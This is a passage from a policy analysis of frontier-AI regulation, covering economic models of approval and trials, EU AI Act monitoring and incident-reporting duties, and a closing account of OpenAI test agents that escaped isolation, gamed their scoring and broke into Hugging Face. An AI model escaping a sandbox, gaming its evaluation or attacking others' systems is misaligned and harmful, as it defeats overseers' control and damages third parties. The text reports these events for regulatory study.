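- **Authorization** gives the regulator control of both release and withdrawal, though the firm still decides when to stop testing and abandon a product.

The best mix of approval, withdrawal and liability rules depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the firm. If they gain little, the regulator should set the approval and withdrawal thresholds at their ideal levels and use liability to discourage firms from pursuing doubtful products for too long. If they gain a lot, the regulator should drop liability and make both thresholds more lenient than the ideal, so that firms keep developing products.

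Henry and colleagues note that real regulators do tend to be lenient, and cite the FAA's delegation of certification work to manufacturers. This is weak support, because agencies can also be lenient when they lack staff or have grown too close to the industry, whereas this regulator is assumed to maximize social welfare. After the 737 MAX crashes, it is hard to see the FAA's leniency as a well-chosen incentive.

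Sudden harm changes the result. In an appendix, Henry and colleagues replace the gradual evidence after release with a single adverse event that strikes a bad product at a random time. Until it happens, everyone grows more confident that the product is good, even if it is bad, so a long record without harm is less reassuring than it looks. When it happens, the regulator withdraws the product at once, but the harm has already occurred. With no withdrawal threshold to adjust, the regulator must rely on approval and liability. Liability is also weak for the worst harms people fear from AI, because no company could pay for them, so the regulator must rely mostly on approval.

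In the 2018 version of the paper, Henry and colleagues similarly call prior approval the natural tool where withdrawal is very costly, as with oil drilling in sensitive areas or genetically modified organisms. If reversal is prohibitively expensive, their model reduces to the classic problem of one irrevocable decision. Publishing a frontier model's weights comes close to that case.

The main model also assumes that test results are public, but frontier AI developers keep most of theirs private. The 2018 version considers a firm that can exaggerate its results but risks a fine that becomes more likely as the exaggeration grows. The regulator works out how much the firm will exaggerate and raises the required score to compensate. To do so, it must know the firm's costs and its chance of being caught, which would be hard for a regulator overseeing a frontier developer. The analysis also assumes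 that the product stays the same while evidence accumulates, but frontier models change during that time.

### When to promise not to reopen a decision

The power to reverse a decision can deter useful projects, because a firm may not start one if it expects to spend heavily and then be ordered to undo it. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that a regulator sometimes does better by approving a project and promising never to review it. The project must benefit society on average, and the firm must expect to profit without later review but lose money with it. This can happen only if society gains more than the firm does from the projects that would survive review.

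They consider compensation even better where it is feasible. The regulator pays the firm enough to make the project worthwhile and keeps its power to stop harmful projects. It could also promise to intervene only against more serious harm, but that promise is hard to enforce because outsiders can't easily see what standard a regulator applied, even though they can see whether it reopened a case.

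A complete promise seems hard to justify for frontier AI. The leading developers expect large profits, so the prospect of review seems unlikely to stop them. The regulator would also give up its power to respond just as the most useful evidence began to arrive. A limited promise, such as advance approval of routine changes that pass agreed tests, is easier to defend. Small companies that build products on somebody else's model might have a stronger claim to protection, because one reversal could ruin them.

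Later review can also lead a firm to behave better beforehand. If a firm knows more than the regulator and profits more from projects that are better for society, it may give up some immediate profit to show that its project deserves to continue. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that Facebook may have limited the forwarding of WhatsApp messages partly to win goodwill with policymakers.

But firms can also make reversal harder. If the firm chooses the reversal cost k itself, it sets k higher than is good for society, because a costlier reversal is less likely to happen. Facebook integrated WhatsApp with its other services after the purchase, which made a later break-up costlier. An AI developer could do something similar by encouraging hospitals or government offices to depend on a single model, even if it doesn't intend to obstruct anyone. This supports release conditions that keep the cost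 of reversal low, such as requiring the developer to keep an older model ready as a replacement.

Conditions on approval can reduce what the regulator learns. Ottaviani and Wickelgren treat conditional approval as much like a refusal if the conditions remove most of the information that release would have produced. For example, if release is limited to a few careful companies, the regulator learns little about what careless or malicious users would do.

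### Why a trial can work better than a tax

Economists usually recommend addressing harm to third parties, such as pollution, with a tax equal to the harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) find in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that such a tax fails for AI when developers are more optimistic than the regulator and keep their beliefs private.

In their model, one developer can release an AI system to everyone or first try it on a limited number of users. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is, but with diminishing returns. Under one version of their formula, a trial with 1% of the users needed to guarantee a result has a 10% chance of producing one. The developer then decides whether to release the system widely. It bears at most the harm that one household bears, while the harm to society includes the harm to every household. Without regulation, it therefore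 runs trials that are too large and releases some systems that do more harm than good.

A tax on actual damage would solve this if everyone agreed on the risks. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance of a loss of 600, while the developer thinks the chance is 1%. The regulator expects the tax to be 60, but the developer expects to pay 6 and releases anyway. Taxing expected damage in advance, using the regulator's estimate, solves part of the problem. But to get the size of the trial right, the regulator must also correct for the developer's optimism about what the trial will show. If it asks developers what they believe, they have a reason to sound more pessimistic than they are, because that lowers their tax.

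An ordinary tax per user can't get developers with different beliefs to run trials of the right size, but it works once the results are in. The regulator can then set the tax at zero for a beneficial system and take all the revenue from a harmful one, which amounts to a ban. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a more elaborate tax, with penalties or subsidies that jump at the right number of users, could get the trial size right.

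The proposed solution is to limit the number of users directly. If the risk is low, the regulator permits full release. Otherwise it caps the number of trial users, then approves wider release or orders withdrawal once it sees the results. The cap works whatever the developer believes, because every developer in the model would want a trial at least that large. It also works when the developer could not afford to pay for the damage. A tax on harm fails in that case, even if everyone agrees on the risks.

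Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a limited release. It shows that such a release is feasible, but Anthropic chose to do it, so it is not evidence of how a compulsory scheme would perform. Guerreiro and colleagues also liken their scheme to the EU's regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. But EU law does not require a frontier developer to run a trial and wait for permission to expand it.

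The weakest assumption for frontier AI is that harm grows in proportion to the number of users. That may be reasonable for misinformation, but one trial user could be enough to cause a biological disaster, and an AI system that escaped its developer's control would not need many users to cause harm. A small trial may also miss rare misuse, or problems that appear only when many copies interact. The scheme also requires that withdrawing a system end the harm. If release is irreversible, Guerreiro and colleagues' rule reduces to permitting a system only when its expected benefits outweigh its expected harm to everyone.

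The paper measures social welfare using the regulator's beliefs, so it assumes that the regulator's caution is correct. A developer that disagreed about the risks would reject that assumption, and the developer might turn out to be right. A trial helps settle such disagreements only if both sides agree in advance on what its results would mean.

### Why firms may stop looking for harm early

Good regulation after a product's release can weaken a firm's reason to look for harm beforehand. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus analyse this effect in *Regulation and responsible innovation* (2026). A firm divides limited resources between developing a product and looking for harm, so every dollar spent looking for harm makes successful development less likely. Figueroa and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on long-term risks, did not deliver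 it, and later disbanded the team.

If the firm finds out how harmful the product is, the finding becomes public. If the firm doesn't find out, the regulator can investigate after release. With proof of harm, the regulator can ban the product or allow it in return for a fine. Without proof, it cannot impose a fine, though the law may let it ban the product as a precaution.

Ideally, whichever of the firm and the regulator can investigate more cheaply should do most of the work, and often both should do some. But Figueroa and colleagues prove that if lawmakers set the fines, the power to ban and the investigation budget so that the regulator acts efficiently, the firm spends nothing on looking for harm.

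A firm has no incentive to investigate whether its product is harmful, for a reason that depends on the size of the expected harm. If the expected harm is smaller than the product's total benefits, an efficient regulator leaves the product on sale when the harm is unknown, so a firm that discovers harm gains nothing and may have to pay a fine. If the expected harm is larger, the regulator bans the product unless someone shows that the harm is tolerable. The firm would then have a reason to investigate if it could keep some of the profit, but the regulator investigates hard enough only if it can collect a fine equal to the firm's whole profit. Fines that high leave the firm with nothing even if it proves its case.

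Lawmakers can restore the incentive by making the regulator less efficient. They can allow precautionary bans, keep fines below profits and limit the investigation budget. The firm then has to produce evidence to stay on the market, and it keeps some profit if it succeeds. This works only if the expected harm exceeds the benefit to consumers, since otherwise the regulator would not ban the product.

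Getting a firm to look for harm isn't always worthwhile. Figueroa and colleagues give a numerical example in which consumers gain 1 from a product and the firm earns 1. At an expected harm of 1.49, the firm should ideally spend 40% of its resources on looking for harm, but the best achievable rules don't induce it to do so and rely on the regulator instead. At 1.65, the best rules switch to precautionary bans, and the firm spends 38%, against an ideal of 43%. These figures come from assumed distributions and are not estimates for any industry, but they fit Carpenter and Ezell's observation that drug companies run trials because the regulator has a veto.

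Competition may weaken the incentive further, because two firms competing for the whole market each spend less on looking for harm than a single firm would. In one example, a firm without a rival spends 47.5% of its resources looking for harm. Two rivals spend nothing on it if the better-funded product almost always wins, and about 31% each if luck plays a large part. In the second case, the chance that at least one of them finds the harm is 52%, higher than for the single firm. Frontier developers compete closely, and if a small lead decides who gets the customers, the relevant case is the first, where neither looks for harm. The 52% figure also holds only if one firm's finding applies to the other's product, which would be only partly true of two AI models.

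Several of Figueroa and colleagues' assumptions fit frontier AI badly. They have in mind products such as asbestos, which a firm can't easily modify after discovering the harm. An AI developer that finds a problem early can often retrain the model or add a safeguard, so their analysis leaves out one benefit of looking for problems. They also assume that a product does no harm while the regulator investigates, which makes learning after release look better than it is. Figueroa and colleagues say that if firms can hide what they find, the regulator becomes more suspicious, which could either strengthen or weaken a firm's incentive to look for problems.

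They also rule out any investigation by the regulator before release. In practice, a government can test a model early if the developer gives it access, and a law can require the developer to look for harm, as the EU AI Act does for models with systemic risk. With such a requirement, the regulator doesn't need to make the search profitable for the developer, but it must be able to tell a serious search from a token one.

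## Monitoring a system after release

Tests before release can miss serious problems even when the regulator is experienced and the product never changes. The best evidence comes from drugs. Downing and colleagues (2017; summarized in Medical Xpress, 2017) tracked all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, with follow-up until February 2017. They counted three kinds of safety event: withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent on a drug's label), and safety communications, in which the FDA alerts doctors and patients to a risk.

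They found 123 such events. Janet Fricker of the cancer news site ecancer reports that 30.8% of the drugs had at least one within ten years of approval, and that the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. Only three of the events were withdrawals. The rest were boxed warnings and safety communications, so the FDA usually left the drug on sale and gave doctors new safety information.

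Rare and slow harms explain much of this. Most of the main trials behind an FDA approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist's report on the study. If a side effect affects one patient in 5,000, a trial in which 1,000 people take the drug has only an 18% chance of producing at least one case. One case would hardly be enough to show that the drug caused it, so a more careful regulator would do no better with the same trial.

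The measured rate of safety problems missed at approval also depends on which events are counted. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on preliminary evidence, between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 36 (69%) had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. That count includes additions to the ordinary warnings on the label, which Downing and colleagues left out. By their narrower definition, at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) had an event.

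It is unclear whether problems with frontier models would surface faster than problems with drugs. A popular model reaches millions of people within days, so a rare failure should happen sooner. But somebody has to notice the failure and connect it to the model, which may have changed in the meantime. If the first warning took four years, the developer would have replaced the model long before then.

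### High-risk systems: Article 72

The EU AI Act requires monitoring after release for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, from the European Commission's online edition of the law, gives the text as of 27 July 2026, including the Digital Omnibus changes.

The provider first writes a monitoring plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation. It must then "actively and systematically" collect, record and analyse data on how the system performs for as long as it is in use. The data may come from deployers (the organizations that use the system) or from other sources. The provider uses the data to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. Where relevant, it must also analyse how the system interacts with other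 AI systems. The monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

The maker of a program that ranks job applications, for example, might ask employers every month how many men and women the program rejected and how often recruiters overruled it. A growing gap in rejections between men and women could mean that the program no longer works as it did in the original tests, perhaps because employers have begun using it for a different kind of job.

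Article 72 covers only the collection and analysis of data, while other parts of the Act require the provider to act on the findings. Under Article 9, the provider must use monitoring data to look for new risks. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and tell deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also inform the authorities. This sequence is reasonable, but the provider carries out almost all of it. Regulators do not routinely receive the monitoring data, so a company that interprets its data too favourably may face no challenge until somebody complains or gets hurt.

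The monitoring rules differ for some organizations. Police forces and other law-enforcement users do not have to supply sensitive operational data, even though a system's mistakes could lead to someone being wrongly detained. Makers of products that already have monitoring rules, such as medical devices, can add the AI requirements to their existing plans if the protection is equivalent. Financial institutions can do the same for some systems, including those that assess whether a customer can repay a loan.

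The original Act told the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. The Digital Omnibus replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. It also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The first providers may therefore see the guidance only three months before they must comply. Because the template is no longer binding, providers can also organize their plans differently, which will make the plans harder for authorities to compare. No provider has yet had to run an Article 72 monitoring system, so there is no evidence of how well the article works.

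Article 72 does not apply to general-purpose models as such, but it can apply to products built on them, including general chatbots and assistants. In draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission proposed to treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and other materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if, for example, other materials suggested that customers could use the system for hiring. Even then, the article would require the provider to monitor compliance with the rules for high-risk systems, but not to look for signs that the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

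### Models with systemic risk: Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce systemic risks from the models' development, release or use. They must also track and report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's legal text, gives post-market monitoring as an example of how to manage these risks continuously, but Article 55 does not mention it by name.

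The details are in the Code of Practice. It is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply with the Act in other ways (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Gardhouse and colleagues counted 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta has refused to sign.

The Code's chapter on safety and security, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to monitor what a released model can do, how it tends to behave, what tools and access it has, and what effects it causes. The Code lists 11 example methods, such as collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse, and analysing usage records while protecting privacy. Signatories must consider the list but need not use any particular method. Those that run their own products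 on the model, as the large developers do with their chatbots and coding tools, must monitor it there too.

Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and, if available, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Testing the version with the fewest safeguards helps show what users could do if they got around the normal protections. A developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days. These terms matter because outside evaluators don't risk losing sales if they find a problem, as a developer may. The requirement does not apply to models that count as similarly safe or safer when compared with a model already assessed.

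If a developer finds that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, it must add safeguards and reassess the model before proceeding, and restrict, withdraw or recall it if necessary. The developer defines "acceptable" in its own safety framework, which it must justify to the AI Office.

Monitoring also feeds into the Model Report, which a developer gives the AI Office when it releases a model. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation. The Code gives these examples:

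- One of the conditions listed in the report has come about.
- The model's abilities, behaviour or access have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing time per answer.
- People are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- Testing methods have improved materially, or new evidence casts doubt on the earlier assessment.

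When a developer changes a model, it must complete a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. When an update is needed for another reason, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete it. It must also update the reports on its most capable released models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The developer normally has five business days after completing an update to send it to the AI Office.

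These rules are much more specific than Article 55, but they leave the developer to judge what is material. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, warn that a developer could make many small changes, call each one immaterial and never trigger an update, even if together they made the model much more capable. The six-month rule partly prevents this for leading models on the market. Its exemption applies only if the model's abilities, behaviour and access "have not changed". It does not mention materiality, so even small changes should lead to a new report within six months. This deadline does not apply to a developer's less capable models.

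Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that the Act "largely relies on reporting that takes place prior to market placement" and so gives authorities information that soon goes out of date. This is a fair account of what authorities routinely receive about high-risk systems. Providers register a system and declare that it complies before they sell it, but they share most of what they learn afterwards only if there is a serious incident or an authority asks.

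The criticism is too strong for models with systemic risk, at least when their developers follow the Code. These developers must report again when a model or its use changes materially, and those with the leading models must also meet the six-month deadline. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that the Act requires updates, but doubt that periodic reports can show how AI agents behave in practice. That doubt is harder to answer, because developers write the updates themselves and a model can gain new tools and thousands of business users between reports. Developers that have not signed the Code have no six-month deadline unless the AI Office persuades them to accept something similar.

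### Models used inside the company

Approval at release comes too late to cover internal deployment, which is also hard to monitor. Kwon and Casper explain why it can be riskier than public use. Companies often remove safeguards for their own researchers, and they may let the model change code, start training runs or direct other models. Employees can retrain it and make several specialized copies without a release to prompt a fresh assessment. Customers, journalists and outside researchers cannot report problems because they have no access to the model.

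The EU AI Act probably covers much of this use, though the legal argument is indirect. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", except systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up commercial AI development would not qualify for this exception. The rules for models, however, refer to placing a model on the market. Kwon and Casper rely on recital 97, under which a model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The recital exempts some purely internal uses, but not for models with systemic risk, which should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding on their own, so it is still unsettled whether the rules for models cover this use.

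Even if the duties apply, the AI Office may learn little. The Code requires developers to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but doesn't require a Model Report until release. Kwon and Casper find that for a model kept inside the company, the AI Office mainly receives the developer's general safety framework and any reports of serious incidents. If the developer later releases the model, the Model Report must describe how the developer has used it, including to develop or test other models. By then, the developer may have been using the model internally for some time.

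California and New York address internal use more directly. Both require developers to submit confidential summaries of internal risk every quarter. Developers' published frameworks must also cover the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. But the states don't receive the underlying test results, and neither law provides an independent way to check the summaries. Both laws require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines that word. The federal bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would leave a larger gap. It defines deployment as providing access to a model outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying a model without complying would not cover one used only by the company's staff.

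Kwon and Casper argue that laws letting regulators demand information on request are limited because a regulator cannot ask about a model it has never heard of. New York reduces this problem by requiring large developers to register every two years, but registration identifies the companies, not their internal models. The EU's notification rule for very large training runs goes somewhat further, since it may alert the AI Office to a powerful model before release. However, the office may not learn how the company's staff use the model or change it after training.

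### Models with published weights

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can study usage records and block an account that seems to be planning an attack. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately, and the developer cannot see those conversations. Users can also retrain their copies to remove safeguards, so the developer's knowledge of the original model applies less well to the versions people are running.

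Some of the Code's methods still work, such as searching software repositories, malware and public forums, but they reveal only uses that leave public traces. Publishing the model lets independent researchers examine it without asking permission, and this counts under the Code as a way of giving evaluators access. Their work may reveal what the model could do, but not how often people use private copies to cause harm.

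Monitoring is therefore most useful before a developer publishes the weights. The Code suggests that a developer might at first keep the weights private, limit access to vetted users and expand it gradually based on monitoring. A developer could run the model on its own servers for several months, study how people misuse it and then decide whether to publish. This would not reveal everything users might do once they could retrain the model. Outside evaluators could reveal some of the rest by testing the version with the fewest safeguards during the same period.

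### Agents and the companies that use them

AI agents, which take actions on their own in pursuit of a goal, can behave quite differently in different workplaces. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its office. The first attempt lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into discounts. Months later, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the shop did much better. But when the same system ran a shop at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. These were informal, low-stakes trials, but they show how a developer could see an agent succeed in one office and wrongly expect it to succeed in another.

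In ordinary business use, several companies may each hold part of the information needed to explain a failure. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a developer knows a model's limitations but not how every customer will use it. The company that adapts the model for an industry knows something about both, and the final user knows its own business but may be unaware of the model's known faults.

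A software company might build a purchasing agent on another developer's model, and the agent might pay through a third company's tool and negotiate with a supplier's agent. If the purchasing agent repeatedly overpays, the model, the tool and the supplier's agent may each appear to work normally in their own company's records. Only someone who could compare all the records would find the cause. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider interactions with other AI systems, but it does not give them a general right to other companies' data. The makers of tools that agents use often fall outside the Act's main categories, so providers' access to that data depends largely on contracts.

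Some problems will not appear in any single company's records, even if those records are complete. Reed and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models and data may make the same choices at the same time without any agreement between their owners. In financial markets, many agents selling at once could make prices fall suddenly. A regulator would need data from many firms to anticipate this.

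Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that one central body, such as the AI Office, collect the information companies already produce under the Act. This would be useful, but it would add no new data. Reed and colleagues want overseers to have access to agents' logs while the agents are running, and expect that only automated supervision could keep up. A recent review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) recommended that the regulator develop AI tools for this purpose. Live access would catch some failures sooner, but expose customers' data and business secrets to more people. Reed and colleagues add that training may teach agents to evade monitoring that interferes with their goal.

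Deployers often have the most direct evidence of harm, because their staff and customers see the results. Article 26 of the Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep logs and suspend use if they have reason to think it poses a risk. Gardhouse and colleagues consider these duties weak. How closely a deployer must monitor depends largely on the provider's instructions, and the Act does not clearly require deployers to adopt the oversight measures the provider recommends. Providers could help by using their instructions to request specific information, such as monthly error rates, although deployers might resist sharing anything that revealed details of their business.

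Deployers may also prefer not to know about problems with their systems. Reed and colleagues observe that careful monitoring creates evidence that a company knew about a problem, while a company that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance. A bank that found bias in its lending software, for example, might have to answer for it under financial, data-protection and AI law at once. In Figueroa and colleagues' economic model, firms avoid looking for harm for much the same reason.

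Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires financial firms that outsource important work to make sure that their suppliers disclose developments that could seriously affect the service, cooperate with the regulator and give access to relevant data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special contract terms for financial firms. An AI regulator could require similar terms that oblige deployers to report failures to developers and developers to tell deployers about known faults. Contracts alone will not persuade a deployer to look for problems that could lead to a penalty. Britain's data-protection regulator takes self-reporting into account when it decides how severely to respond to a breach, which gives companies some reason to look.

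## Duties to report serious incidents

Developers keep most of their routine monitoring data to themselves, but incident-reporting laws require them to report the most serious events to a public authority, usually within days. How much the authority learns depends on details such as which events count and when the deadline starts. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and commentators still disagree about whether EU law required OpenAI to report the incident.

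### The parts of a reporting duty

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, divide the design of a reporting system into seven dimensions, starting with its policy goal. A system meant to help an industry learn from its mistakes needs many reports, including reports of near misses, and has to reassure the people who send them. A system meant to catch and punish offenders can work with fewer reports, but the people sending them will be more guarded. Most AI laws try to do both, which partly explains why their details conflict.

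The definition of an incident determines what a developer must report. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The harm must have already happened, so a near miss doesn't count. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticizes the Act's threshold for "serious" as vague compared with the OECD's definitions. For high-risk systems, the Commission's draft guidance would narrow the fundamental-rights category to significant interference on a large scale, such as credit scoring that excludes people with names from certain regions, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft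 guidance for serious AI incidents*.

The law must also specify how strong the causal link has to be. The words "or indirectly" matter because AI often causes harm through somebody else's decision, as when a recruiter rejects an applicant because of a program's score. A company can rarely prove the cause within days, so Article 73 of the Act, the reporting rule for high-risk systems, requires a report once the provider finds a reasonable likelihood of a link. Even a reasonable likelihood may be hard to establish when many agents interact. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* objects that the draft guidance assumes that a single agent fails on a single occasion.

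A reporting deadline can run from when the incident happens, when the company learns of it, or when the company learns that its own AI was involved. Later starting points are fairer to a company that could not have known, but they also let a developer with poor monitoring discover an incident months late and still meet its deadline. Article 73 partly guards against this, because the deadline can also run from when the deployer learns of the incident. Freshfields, a law firm, reports that the draft guidance would give deployers 24 hours to inform the provider.

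Early reports are usually incomplete, so the better-designed duties have stages. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a first report of what the developer knows, updates at least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the developer's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. Developers later add a root cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses. They must keep the documentation for at least five years. California requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model.

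Confidentiality makes it less risky for a developer to be frank. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and EU authorities must protect trade secrets. The Commission also states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although the law firm act legal doubts that this will necessarily hold in practice. But other developers and researchers may learn nothing from a confidential report. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that does not identify the companies.

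Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report and notify the Commission immediately. The provider must investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil later analysis of the causes. The Act sets no deadline for the AI Office to act on a report about a general-purpose model. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, worry that reports will sit in state agencies with little authority to respond. They criticize some state laws for limiting the sharing of what developers reveal about internal use, and point out that the EU AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with non-EU governments that agree to protect it.

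### The duties compared

The table sets out the main terms of the European, Californian and New York duties.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c), with the Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events covered | The four harms in the Act's definition | The same four harms; the Code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | "Critical safety incidents": three kinds that involve actual harm, and one that involves deception by a model | Same definition as California |
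| Clock starts | Provider or, where applicable, deployer becomes aware of the incident | Under the Code, developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | Developer discovers the incident | Developer learns of the incident |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the other harms | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 72 hours |
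| Recipient | Market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Binding in December 2026? | No; the high-risk rules apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, since January 2026 | No; from 1 January 2027 |

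Only the duties in Article 55 and SB 53 bind developers now. The deadlines in the Code apply to companies that signed it. A developer that hasn't signed still has to report "without undue delay", but the Act doesn't set a number of days.

New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, but both apply to very few events. Under their shared definition, which Illinois also uses, an incident generally has to injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, even without such harm, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Governments would hear about most of the harmful events anyway, as Arnold and Llerena observe, so a 72-hour deadline is of little use for those events.

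### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking and meant to isolate the agents from the internet and each other.

The agents got around that isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

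METR, an independent evaluator, had unusually good access. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, but METR says this took out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

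OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* gives the same main facts and adds that the agents compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the incident primarily to an internal research prototype that it did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, was also involved.

The known harm to Hugging Face was modest. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and some service credentials, with no evidence that they tampered with public models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and went to the police. Hugging Face published the disclosure on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July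 that the attackers were its own models.

### Whether EU law required a report

The break-in easily meets the first parts of the EU definition. The agents were AI systems, their conduct was at least a malfunction, and OpenAI accepts that they caused the break-in. The number of agents, in the hundreds, doesn't complicate the causal link much because one company was running them all.

The harm is the difficult part:

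- Nobody died, and no published account mentions harm to anyone's health.
- Many AI developers depend on Hugging Face, but even if it counted as critical infrastructure, the disruption was neither long nor irreversible.
- A breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights might have occurred if the agents took personal data, but none of the published accounts reports this. The European Commission (2025) guidance on this part of the definition, itself only a draft, is also confined to high-risk systems.
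- Serious harm to property is the best remaining candidate. Hugging Face lost control of some data and paid for a clean-up, but whether data counts as property here, and how much damage is serious, is unclear.

The case for a mandatory report looks weak on the words of the Act alone. It is much stronger under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, because the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches expressly includes cyberattacks. But a voluntary code cannot add a fifth harm to the four in the Act, so OpenAI could argue that the deadline applies only to cyberattacks that also cause one of those four. That reading, though, would make the five-day category largely redundant.

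A second dispute is whether the Act covers tests at all. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the Centre for European Policy, Küsters concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules because the test was internal, the model was unreleased, and Article 55 applies to providers of models on the market. Küsters sees this as a structural gap, since developers run their most demanding tests before release.

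Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, take the opposite view, that OpenAI had to report this incident. But they warn that developers may not have to report similar events in future, and the full title of their article ends "If We're Lucky". Luck could matter because the duty to report may depend on which models were being tested. The European Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a released product, available in Europe, whose provider already has reporting duties. That argument would not have applied if OpenAI had tested only the prototype, even if the agents had done the same damage.

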